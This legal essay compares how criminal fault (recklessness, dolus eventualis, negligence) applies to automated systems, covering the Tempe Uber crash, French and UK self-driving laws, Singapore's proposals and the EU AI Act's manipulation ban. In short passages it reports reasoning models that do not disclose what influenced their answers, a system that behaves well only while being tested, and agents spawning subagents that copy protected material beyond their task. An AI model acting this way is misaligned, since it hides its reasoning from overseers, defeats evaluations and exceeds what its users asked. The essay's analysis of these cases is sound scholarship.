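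Nobody has settled what the outside standard should be. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes that AI researchers adopt the law's reasonable person, who is more careful than the average person and, for example, does not text while driving. Ashton reports that if a single standard applies to people and machines, human drivers could become liable for mistakes that almost any human would make as automated cars improve. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers developers who offer a range of automated investment assistants, some more cautious than others, and concludes that no general rule can determine when an assistant's appetite for risk makes its developer reckless.

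### Two systems that do the same thing

An invented example shows where the two schemes differ. An automated system can take an action that brings a gain of 10 and has a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm. Society values the harm at 5,000, while system A weighs it at 1,000 and system B at 5. Each system acts if the gain is larger than the probability of harm multiplied by the weight it gives that harm.

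- System A expects 10 − (0.005 × 1,000) = 5, so it acts.
- System B expects 10 − (0.005 × 5) = 9.975, so it acts.
- Society expects 10 − (0.005 × 5,000) = −15, so neither system should act.

If the law treated the systems as people, both would be reckless under the Model Penal Code, provided that the risk is substantial and that taking it is a gross deviation from proper conduct. Both had the same estimate and took the same unjustified risk, with an expected social harm of 25 for a gain of 10. How little B cared about the harm might affect the sentence, or show extreme indifference if someone died, but a finding of recklessness would not depend on it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also gives both the same degree of blame, 0.005, if holding back has no drawback in itself.

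Continental lawyers would get different answers depending on their theory of dolus eventualis.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's formula: would it act if the harm were certain? | No, since 10 − 1,000 = −990: conscious negligence | Yes, since 10 − 5 = 5: dolus eventualis |
| Probability theory: was the harm likely enough? | Conscious negligence, if 1 in 200 is below the threshold | The same |
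| The Turin test: did it picture the harm, weigh it against the goal and go ahead? | Dolus eventualis | Dolus eventualis |

The Turin test gives the strangest result. The Italian judges wanted a narrow category, and it is narrow for people, because few of them consciously weigh a death against a goal. Systems like these weigh every harm they can represent, so they would meet the test whenever they took a risk, however careful they were. The German requirement of serious trust fits no better. System A estimates a 1 in 200 chance of harm, counts that as a cost of 5, and proceeds without trusting that the harm won't happen.

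Frank's formula at least separates the two systems, and arguably it should. A would stop if the probability of harm rose above 1 in 100, because the expected cost would then exceed the gain. B would act even if the harm were certain. B is therefore more dangerous to leave running, and its indifference resembles what people condemn in someone who does not care whether others get hurt.

The objection is that Frank's formula draws the line between intent and negligence in an odd place. With these numbers, a system acts whenever it weighs the harm below 2,000. The formula counts the act as intentional if the weight is below 10, and as negligent if it is between 10 and 2,000. Weights of 9 and 11 are therefore classified differently, although they lead to almost identical behaviour. The classification also does not depend on how society values the harm.

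If the chance of harm falls to 0.001 and nothing else changes, the expected social harm falls to 5, which is less than the gain of 10. A system that valued the harm exactly as society does would now act too, so the risk is justified and neither A nor B is reckless. But B would still act if the harm were certain, so it still has dolus eventualis under Frank's formula. Its only protection is the continental doctrine of permitted risk, under which taking a socially accepted risk within the rules is not wrongful even if harm follows.

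In practice both schemes would probably acquit B, but for different reasons. Under American law, taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. Continental law would still find intent but excuse the conduct under a separate doctrine, which applies only if the activity has rules or an accepted practice. A new kind of machine may have neither. A prosecutor could then argue that B's maker set the weight absurdly low, and the maker could answer that a perfectly careful system would have done the same thing.

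### Small risks across a large fleet

Ashton points out that a tiny chance of harm can become a near certainty when a machine repeats an action often enough. Suppose a fleet of automated taxis makes ten million trips, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The expected number of deaths is ten. If the trips are independent, the chance of no deaths is 0.999999 raised to the power of ten million, or about 0.00005. The chance of at least one death is therefore about 99.995%.

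The maker plainly does not know that any one trip will kill someone. For the fleet as a whole, though, a death is "practically certain", the phrase the Model Penal Code uses to define knowledge. It is also virtually certain in the English sense, and a German lawyer might see dolus directus of the second degree. Frank's formula also gives different results for a single trip and for the fleet, because a company that would cancel any trip it knew to be fatal may still launch a fleet that it knows will kill someone.

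In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the American legal scholar Kenneth Simons distinguishes statistical knowledge that an activity will harm someone from knowledge that a particular act will harm a particular person. A construction firm may be confident that some workers will be hurt putting up a large building, but the law does not treat it like someone who drops a beam on a worker below. Simons largely defends this difference, since adding up enough small risks could otherwise turn ordinary activity into knowing harm. For private compensation claims, a comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* similarly limits knowledge of harm to cases involving a particular victim or a small, localised group.

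One reply is that the lives of the ten people who die matter no less because nobody could name them in advance. Another is that a driver's risks accumulate over a career through thousands of separate decisions, while a taxi company may create all the risk at once by approving one version of its software. The insurance bomber also makes one decision and need not know any passenger's name.

Both replies have force, but if knowledge alone is enough for serious liability, they would also make a bus operator or the builder of a motorway liable, since either can make the same calculation as the taxi company. They differ from the bomber because their activity may be worth its risks. The test for recklessness already takes this into account, but the Model Penal Code's test for knowledge does not, so a company found to have knowledge would need a separate defence, such as the Code's rule on choosing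 the lesser evil.

Recklessness also handles scale more consistently. If the benefit of one trip outweighs its expected harm, the same is true of ten million such trips, because benefit and harm grow together. Precautions are the exception. A software fix that costs €1 million and halves the risk would be an absurd expense for a single trip, but across the fleet it would save five lives, and refusing it could be reckless. A court that looked only at one trip might think the risk too small to be "substantial" under the American definition.

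A company's knowledge can also become more specific. If accident reports show that the taxis repeatedly fail to detect wheelchair users at one crossing, the company can identify a small group of likely victims. Simons's distinction then protects the company much less. So does the comparison of costs, because the company could simply route the taxis around the crossing.

### Whose state of mind counts

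Courts have already had to look for a state of mind behind an automated decision, though in a contract dispute rather than a criminal trial. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered trades that two companies' programs had arranged without human involvement. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. Ashton recounts that B2C2's programmer had set an extreme price nine months before the trades so that the program could keep working without market data. When a fault at Quoine cut off the data, Quoine's software treated the extreme price as the market price and closed other customers' positions at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

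Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other customers had been mistaken about the price. Under the common-law rule, Quoine had to prove that B2C2 actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a body of law that softens strict legal rules, had a more flexible rule, under which Quoine could instead prove that B2C2 ought to have known of the mistake and had behaved unconscionably. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades when the programs made them.

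According to Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), a law firm's note on the case, the court asked whether the programmer had known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of such a mistake. The majority found that he lacked the necessary knowledge, so Quoine's defence failed. Lord Mance wrote in dissent that the law must adapt to algorithms in a way that produces the results "reason and justice would lead one to expect".

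The Court of Appeal also disagreed with the trial judge about timing. The trial judge had looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code (the passage is quoted in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*). The Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment of the contract (WongPartnership, *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*). If a criminal court took the same approach to a robot, it could consider test results and accident reports that reached the maker after the engineers finished the software but before the injury.

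*Quoine* is a less certain guide to systems that learn. Both companies' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and could not develop new responses. The programmer had chosen the disputed price himself, whereas nobody chooses most of a trained system's individual responses. The people whose knowledge matters may instead be those who set its training goal, tested it or approved its release, and they may all be different people.

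Prosecutors cannot easily get around this by treating the company as the machine's accomplice. Ashton explains that helping or encouraging a crime normally requires that someone else commits one, and a machine cannot. An algorithm's intent, under one of the formal definitions, would therefore only be evidence about its maker. System B's low weight might show that its designers did not care about the harm, but it might also come from a typing error or from training that went wrong unnoticed.

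Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would organise such evidence by treating a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. They then map how developers, businesses and users influenced the system, so that a court can trace fault back to people without giving the machine legal personality. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI agent for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user's instruction was lawful and general, so the agents' conduct alone is weak evidence of the user's intent, though it may be stronger evidence about a developer who gave them no limits.

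The proxies are easier to apply to some grades of fault than to others. A system that persistently works towards a harmful result suggests purpose somewhere in its design, and missing safeguards suggest carelessness. But a German court would need to know whether a manager accepted a possible injury or trusted that it would not happen, and neither fact shows this.

### Reading knowledge from company records

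Much of what a company knows about its systems is in test reports and logs that no single employee has read in full. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes to measure that knowledge by how quickly and how reliably the company could establish a fact. The score for one method of finding out is:

*score = 1 / (1 + cost / reference cost) × (1 − error rate)*

A database search that takes a tenth of the reference time and has a 2% error rate scores about 0.89. The company's score for the fact is the highest score among the methods available to it, and the company counts as able to know the fact if that score passes a threshold. The threshold would depend on the stakes and the legal standard.

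Perrier then connects the measure to the common-law grades. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a reliable check. If a good check was available and the company did not run it, it has constructive knowledge, meaning the law treats it as knowing. It is wilfully blind if it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable check. It is reckless if it uses a system despite a record of dangerous errors. In Perrier's example, a carmaker tests its vision software only in sunshine, sees high error rates in simulated winter conditions, and sends the cars out in snow anyway. A company is negligent if it never builds the systems needed to find such problems.

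The scheme is attractive because a court could examine dated documents instead of relying on managers' memories. But it does not establish the conscious disregard that recklessness requires, because the person who approved the release may never have opened the file containing the warning. Perrier also suggests that using a high-stakes system without any validation could itself be evidence of recklessness. That would remove the advantage a company might gain by not testing, but it drops the usual requirement of awareness of the risk.

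The score can also mislead a court that reads it as a measure of safety. Perrier describes a medical device with a permitted failure rate of 0.05%. A reliable check finds a rate of 0.1%, and Perrier treats this as a low score for the claim that the device is safe. But under Perrier's formula, a low score means only that the company has no good way to find out whether the device is safe. The company in the example has a reliable check and has learned from it that the device is unsafe.

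Very rare harms are a problem for any approach based on test records. If trips are independent and the risk is constant, the taxi company would need about three million trips without a death to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one death per million trips. It may have far fewer before release. A prosecutor would then have to show that the company was aware of a risk whose size it did not know, though knowledge would become easier to prove as accidents accumulated.

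### When there is no number to find

Systems A and B are easier to examine than most real systems, because an examiner can read their estimates and weights. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes some older agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which makes their intent straightforward to find. It contrasts them with modern agents, which mostly learn through training and don't have their intentions written down anywhere.

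The gap is widest in model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions tend to earn rewards without learning to predict what those actions will cause. Such a system might avoid pedestrians because it lost points for collisions in training, yet have no estimate of the chance of hitting one. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) tries to apply Duff's definition of intent to these systems. Under that definition, a person wants a result, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A reward can stand in for wanting the result, and training does make rewarded actions more frequent. But the paper concedes that it may be stretching the idea of belief, since the system has no model of what follows from its actions. Ashton's third condition has the same problem, because it depends on the system's own estimate.

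The written reasoning that many newer AI models produce before they act may not fill the gap. Perrier warns that it is often unclear whether this reasoning contributes to the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and studied the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. So if a model wrote "the risk to pedestrians is negligible", that would not prove that it took the risk into account, let alone that it trusted no one would be hurt.

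Behaviour is better evidence. An examiner can often answer Frank's question about a program by rerunning the decision with the harm made certain, which nobody can do with a person. A simulation could raise the chance of an injury step by step and record when the system stops. A would stop just above 1 in 100, and B would never stop. The result is useful only if the system behaves the same way in the simulation as in the street, and even then it describes only the machine. To show what the managers accepted, a prosecutor would need to know whether anyone ran that test before the release, and who saw the result.

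## Criminal fault when an automated car causes harm

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if something went wrong, but she was looking down.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it did so, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing. They had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever their software was driving. Some months earlier,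 the company had cut the crew from two people to one.

### Who answered for the death in Tempe

In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide under Arizona law, which defines the grades of fault much as the Model Penal Code does. Prosecutors said she had been watching a television show on her phone, but her lawyers said she had only been listening to it. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

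Endangerment carries a lighter penalty than negligent homicide and does not require a death, but it does require recklessness. Vasquez was therefore charged with failing to notice a risk but convicted of consciously disregarding one. Her conviction came from a plea bargain, which is a compromise, so it is weak evidence of what she was thinking that night.

No prosecutor charged Uber. The local county attorney's office had once worked with the company on a road safety campaign, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney announced in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without publicly explaining why. Arizona's criminal code may explain the decision. For most felonies, a company is guilty only if a director or senior manager took part in the criminal conduct, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. A company can also be guilty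 of failing to perform a specific legal duty, but Arizona had imposed few such duties on companies testing automated cars.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its safety drivers weakly, and the state for its lack of oversight. Only Vasquez, the safety driver, was criminally prosecuted.

### Why ordinary negligence fits badly

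Giannini and Kwik (2023) argue in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* that automated driving undermines the assumptions behind criminal negligence, mainly foreseeability. Someone who sets off with defective brakes can foresee a crash, but the owner of an automated car can't foresee one caused by a malfunction due to a reflection off a rooftop. Even the designers may be unable to explain what a trained system will do. Everyone knows that machines sometimes fail, so if that knowledge were enough for guilt, the law would come close to strict liability. Courts therefore have to decide whether a defendant must have been able to foresee that this particular family might die, that the car might hit a pedestrian, or only that something might go wrong.

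The argument that the harm was unforeseeable is stronger for owners than for manufacturers. Uber's engineers could have realised that their car might hit a pedestrian at night without predicting the exact sequence of misclassifications. A manufacturer with a large fleet may know that some deaths are practically certain.

Giannini and Kwik also doubt that a human supervisor has enough control to deserve blame. People who passively watch a machine become less attentive, and may need several seconds after an alarm to understand what is happening. A law that makes them responsible from the moment the alarm sounds may demand something no driver could do. Giannini and Kwik treat Tempe as a textbook case of automation complacency, in which a person trusts a mostly reliable system and stops paying attention. They regard this as the human's failure if the system handed over control properly and left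 enough time to act. But they add that an employer's culture, or exaggerated promises about the system, may have encouraged it. American civil suits over Tesla's driver assistance involve a similar dispute over inattentive drivers.

Responsibility is also spread among many people. In Giannini and Kwik's example, a crash results from careless data labelling, a programmer's oversight, lazy quality control, a faulty sensor and a board rushing to make a profit. None of the people involved may have foreseen that their contribution would help to kill someone months later. Owners have a reason to learn as little as possible about their cars, since ignorance makes negligence harder to prove.

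Courts would also need a standard of care for developers. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) note that a court must find out what the developers could have done better technically and then decide how much caution society should require of a new product. A very strict standard could delay cars that would reduce accidents overall. Gless and Whalen-Bridge also consider whether exposing people to a somewhat unpredictable robot could be criminally negligent in itself. They concede that this view might be reasonable when such robots first appear, but in the long run they prefer strict licensing and civil compensation.

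### France: the manufacturer replaces the driver

France changed its Highway Code by an ordinance of April 2021. Article L123-1, printed in Legifrance's *Code de la route* (2022), relieves the driver of criminal liability for offences resulting from the car's manoeuvres while an automated system controls it under the system's conditions of use. The driver must stay ready to take over. Liability returns when the driver takes control, or fails to do so by the end of the transition period after a takeover request from the system. The driver also remains liable for ignoring police instructions or failing to give way to emergency vehicles.

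Under article L123-2, the manufacturer or its authorised representative is liable in place of the driver. If the car kills or injures someone, the manufacturer is criminally liable when a prosecutor proves fault under article 121-3 of the Penal Code. If the car commits a minor traffic offence, the manufacturer owes the fine, and article L123-2 does not mention fault.

Under Article 121-3 of the French Penal Code, courts judge negligence by the care normally expected of someone with the defendant's tasks, powers and resources. Individuals who caused the harm only indirectly, as an engineer usually would, are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety duty, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk of which they could not have been unaware. Companies do not get this protection, so a court could convict a carmaker of negligent killing while acquitting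 every engineer who worked on the car.

The rules relieving drivers took effect on 1 September 2022, according to *Analyse et statistiques* (2024), a yearbook from the French carmakers' association, CCFA. *LOI no 2025-622 du 9 juillet 2025 créant l’homicide routier* (2025) created an offence of road homicide for drivers who kill unintentionally in aggravating circumstances such as drunkenness, speeding or using a hand-held phone. The final text, in the Sénat's *Proposition de loi créant l’homicide routier* (2025), adds this offence to those for which a manufacturer can be liable. It is unclear how courts will apply it to manufacturers, because drunkenness and phone use apply only to human drivers, although an automated car could exceed the speed limit.

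Giannini and Kwik think the driver's duty to stay ready severely weakens the immunity, because a driver who gets too little time to respond becomes liable again. The French rules also depend heavily on the system's conditions of use, which the manufacturer defines (French Ministry of Ecology, *Ordinance n° 2021-443*, 2021). A manufacturer could reduce its exposure by writing narrow conditions. French law limits this tactic by requiring the system, before the driver switches it on, to tell the driver that it can take control under those conditions. The Highway Code also requires manufacturers to protect the recorded driving data and give investigators access to it, so a court can often check who was in control.

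### The United Kingdom: immunity for the user and honesty from the company

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car the "user-in-charge" while the automated feature is on. That person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. They lose this immunity once the transition period following a request to take over has ended, unless the car then fails to meet certain authorisation requirements. They also lose it if they tamper with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised locations or circumstances. The defendant must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended.

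The user-in-charge's immunity covers only driving. They commit an offence if, when they switched the feature on, it would have been obvious to a "competent and careful user" that the car was in a dangerous state. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant noticed the danger, yet the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies. The same maximum applies to a person who causes a death by using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. That person has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, the relevant facts.

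Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the car drives (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a guide by the law firm SHMA). Unlike a French manufacturer, this company does not take on the driver's criminal liability. If its car drives badly, the regulator can impose civil sanctions such as fines and compliance notices, or withdraw the authorisation. The scheme's benchmark is that automated cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers (39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).

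The new crimes for companies mostly concern information. Under section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information that it has a duty to provide. Information is relevant to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the car is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew the information was false, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. By contrast, employees named in an official notice are guilty of giving a false answer only if they knew it was false or were reckless about it. Destroying information is an offence only if the person intended to keep accurate information from the government.

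The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but its provisions on users-in-charge did not take effect immediately. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, a person behind the wheel in late 2026 cannot yet rely on the new immunity.

Giannini and Kwik assessed the 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, on which Parliament based the Act. They welcomed the clear line between a driver and a user-in-charge. They criticised the report for not specifying how long a driver should have to take over, and recommended testing this on real people. They also wanted users to have a special licence and compulsory training, so that nobody could claim not to know how the car works.

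When a police officer signals an automated car to stop, the driver in France must obey, even though the system has control. Under the Law Commissions' proposals for Britain, the car has to detect the situation and either stop or ask the user to take over. The proposals protect a user who has reasonably stopped watching the road, but they rely on the car to detect the officer.

### Singapore: offences for any computer program

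In 2018 a government committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code proposed two offences covering harm from any AI system, not just cars. Each carried a penalty of up to one year in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 Singapore dollars, or both. Parliament reformed the Code the following year without adopting either offence.

One draft offence covers anyone who rashly, negligently or knowingly makes, alters or uses a program in a way that endangers people, even if nobody is hurt. Rashness in Singapore's law resembles recklessness, because on one view it requires awareness of the risk.

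The other applies to a person who has a program under their care that is likely to cause injury, or any "danger or annoyance to the public". The person is guilty if they knowingly fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Giannini and Kwik think this goes too far. On their reading, a person must know that they are not taking precautions, but need not know that the program is dangerous. They also ask how likely the harm must be, and whether every system that learns would qualify. The wording allows a narrower reading, since it is hard to knowingly omit precautions against a danger you have never noticed, but "annoyance" would still cover a great many programs.

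In 2021, a committee of the Singapore Academy of Law also used the term "user-in-charge", but defined it much more broadly than the British did, to cover anyone who controls, approves or has a duty to oversee an AI system. The committee thought that courts could often adapt ordinary negligence, and that legislators could set specific duties for particular technologies, such as a duty to take over a car when a road is closed. It rejected legal personhood for AI systems. It also suggested borrowing from workplace safety law, which requires employers to take whatever precautions are reasonably practicable. For AI, this duty would fall on whoever is closest to the system and best able to prevent harm.

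| | France | United Kingdom | Singapore's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is relieved | The driver, while the system has control under its conditions of use | The user-in-charge, for the way the car drives | Nobody expressly |
| Who takes on liability | The manufacturer or its representative | The self-driving entity, through civil sanctions and information offences | Whoever makes, alters, uses or has care of the program |
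| For which failures | Deaths, injuries and traffic offences caused by the system | Bad driving (civil sanctions); false or withheld safety information (crimes) | Creating a danger; failing to take reasonable steps |
| State of mind | Negligence for deaths and injuries; none specified for traffic fines | None for the company's main information offences, but diligence is a defence | Rashness, negligence or knowledge, depending on the offence |
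| Position in late 2026 | In force since 2022, amended in 2025 | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 | Proposals only |

### The Tempe facts before a continental court

A German prosecutor would probably charge Vasquez with negligent killing. To prove intent, the prosecutor would have to show that she accepted that a pedestrian might die. She had driven the same route many times without an accident, which suggests that she trusted the car, even if carelessly. Unlike H., the driver in the Berlin race, she had not made herself unable to react, since she could have looked up at any moment. If she had never thought about the danger, her negligence would be unconscious, but the offence would be the same.

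The prosecutor could also investigate the managers who removed the second crew member and the engineers who disabled the emergency braking. Vasquez's carelessness would not automatically excuse them, since more than one person can negligently cause the same death. Aviation experience shows that people who monitor machines can become complacent, so a manager could have foreseen that a lone safety driver might stop watching. A court would still have to find that a particular manager's decision caused the death. Uber itself could face only a regulatory fine.

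The company would be more exposed to criminal liability in France, where a court can convict it of negligent killing because of its representatives' ordinary negligence. The 2021 ordinance would not protect Vasquez, because her job was to supervise the test car constantly. If the same crash happened today, a prosecutor might consider road homicide, which carries up to seven years in prison. Phone use counts as a qualifying circumstance only if the driver is holding the phone, so a prosecutor who could not prove that would need another circumstance, such as a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty.

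### From foresight to duties

France has a civil-law system and England a common-law one, but both make a person's liability for an automated car's driving depend largely on that person's role. Someone who properly switches the system on and responds to its requests is generally not liable for its driving, whatever faults they might have foreseen. This might suggest that automated driving has made the traditional grades of fault less important in both traditions.

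Even before automation, the main English and French offences for fatal driving did not depend on foresight. English law judges dangerous driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver, and French law punishes negligent killing. The larger change is in who has to meet the standard and what they must do. Drivers had to watch the road, whereas a user-in-charge has to respond when the car signals them to take control, and a company has to keep its car safe and tell the regulator the truth about it.

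State of mind still matters in both countries. French courts consider whether an engineer who indirectly caused a death could have been unaware of a grave risk, and British law requires knowledge or recklessness to convict an employee who gives a false answer. The Law Commissions studied the French ordinance, so the two countries did not reach their rules entirely separately. The Commissions criticised the ordinance because they thought it unrealistic to expect drivers to check detailed terms of use before switching on a system.

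The two countries also chose different duties for companies. France applied its existing offences of negligent killing and injury to the manufacturer, while Britain created offences about what a company tells its regulator. The difference between continental and common-law fault does not explain this choice, because ordinary negligence exists in both traditions.

One objection to the British choice is that it punishes inaccurate reporting instead of dangerous cars. A company might be guilty because of an inaccurate safety report even if its car never hurts anyone, but it commits no information offence if it honestly reports a poor car that later kills someone. For example, Uber cut the crew and disabled the emergency braking before the Tempe crash, and neither decision would have been an offence under section 24 if Uber had given the government accurate and complete information about it.

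Supporters of these offences can reply that the regulator cannot stop a dangerous car if the company hides the danger. If Uber had been obliged to report that its safety drivers now worked alone and that the emergency braking was off, officials could have intervened before anyone died. The offence is also much easier to connect to a person. Giannini and Kwik consider the Law Commissions' version a relatively effective answer to the problem of many hands, because prosecutors can examine a specific report instead of tracing a death back through years of engineering. The Act also lets the government require each company to nominate an individual responsible for its information. The offence is still partly tied to the harm. According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, criminal liability can follow when false safety information leads to death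 or serious injury.

This is a good reason to have the information offences, but they do not cover a company that gives honest information about an unsafe car. In Britain the regulator can suspend that company's authorisation or fine it, but a criminal court could convict it only under the general law, for example of corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors would then have to work out who decided what, as they would have had to at Uber. A French prosecutor could charge the manufacturer with negligent killing without having to prove the gross breach that corporate manslaughter requires.

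## Why the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation does not require intent

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers AI systems in most industries. It imposes duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use one professionally. Article 5 prohibits a few practices outright. Points (a) and (b), which have applied since 2 February 2025, ban systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause or are likely to cause serious harm. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if nobody there meant to manipulate or hurt anyone.

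### From purpose to effect

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU's *BE comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of Belgian comments, reproduces the draft's wording. Point (a) covered only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", and only if a system used them "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Point (b) covered systems that exploited a group's age or disability, again "in order to" distort behaviour. A regulator would therefore have had to show that the purpose was to distort behaviour. One of the draft's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, also referred to an "intention" to distort.

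The member states' governments then proposed changes in the Council of the EU. Eighteen of them sent written comments, and on 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, circulated the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). The text replaced the recital's reference to an intention to distort behaviour with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting it. It also added that a provider need not intend the harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulation.

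Slovenia did not name the government that had asked for this change, and left it out of its summary of the main changes. Belgium is not an obvious candidate, because it had asked for definitions of "subliminal technique" and of the harm, and for a clearer causal link between them. Those requests would have made the ban more precise but not wider.

The European Parliament widened the ban in other ways. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, credits Parliament's amendments with adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones. It also credits Parliament with protecting people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, but Slovenia's draft already protected them. The Council approved its position in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023 (Digital Watch, *EU AI Act*, 2023). The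 effect test probably came from the Council, because the provisional agreement between the two, reproduced unofficially in Algolia's *Article 5*, contains the same phrase as Slovenia's draft, "with the objective to or the effect of".

The drafts do not explain the change, but it probably had two reasons. First, critics thought the original ban too weak. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, a report on the Commission's draft, found that the ban covered only "a very rare and narrow set of practices". Second, the Slovenian recital described the ban as complementary to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU consumer law against misleading and aggressive selling. Under that law, a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. If the AI Act's ban had required a purpose, it would have been easier to escape than the rules for ordinary traders.

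### The conditions of the final text

Point (a) applies when a company markets or uses an AI system that meets several conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025) explain each condition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The ban applies only to systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A system might flash images too briefly for anyone to notice, or imitate a relative's voice to obtain money. What the system does is a question of fact, although the word "purposefully" appears to add a requirement about state of mind.

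For the ban to apply, a technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Either is enough, so the ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. An effect that has not happened yet also counts if scientific knowledge and information about real users indicate that the system is likely to produce it.

Under point (a), the distortion must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. This condition concerns the user's state of mind, not the intent of the system's provider or deployer. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can look at particular individuals if the system tailors its manipulation to each person. The European Commission explains that point (b) omits this condition because the people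 it protects are already less able to make informed decisions.

The ban applies only if the changed behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. For example, a chatbot that uses subliminal cues to help people stop smoking is outside the ban, because their discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The test of likelihood is objective, so a provider's sincere belief that its product was harmless is not a defence in itself.

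The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Recital 29 deals with causes outside the system that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, which may include events in a user's private life that make them depressed. In the 2021 draft, a similar sentence prevented regulators from presuming an intention to distort behaviour in such cases. The final recital still refers to intention, but this matters less now that the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. The European Commission instead treats such causes as breaking the causal link.

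The guidelines also bring back an element of fault. In assessing whether harm was reasonably likely, regulators should consider whether the provider could have foreseen it and took suitable precautions. This resembles negligence, because carelessly failing to foresee harm is no excuse. Under point (b), the provider's awareness can also matter, which is closer to recklessness. A system that disadvantages poor people only because its training data were biased does not automatically exploit them. But a provider does exploit them if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to harm them seriously, and does nothing about it.

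### "Purposefully manipulative" without a human purpose

The ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, so it seems odd that a company can break it without intending to manipulate anyone. A defence lawyer could argue that the word requires somebody to have meant to manipulate people, even if nobody meant to harm them.

The European Commission rejects the argument that "purposefully" requires human intent. It reads the word as describing the technique, which must be designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively aim" to do so. A system may learn manipulative behaviour without anyone intending it, either from its training data or because the behaviour earned higher ratings from the people who judged its answers. The Commission's guidelines treat deception the same way. One of their examples is a system that learns to detect when someone is testing it and suspends its undesirable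 behaviour until the test is over.

Under the guidelines, the objective can belong to the system rather than to any person, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes "implicit objectives". This standard is looser than Ashton's definition of intent for algorithms, which requires the system itself to estimate that its action could cause the result.

However, a technique is not purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company took suitable precautions against any serious harm that was reasonably likely. Similarly, a chatbot that invents facts by mistake may fall outside the ban on deception if its provider warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

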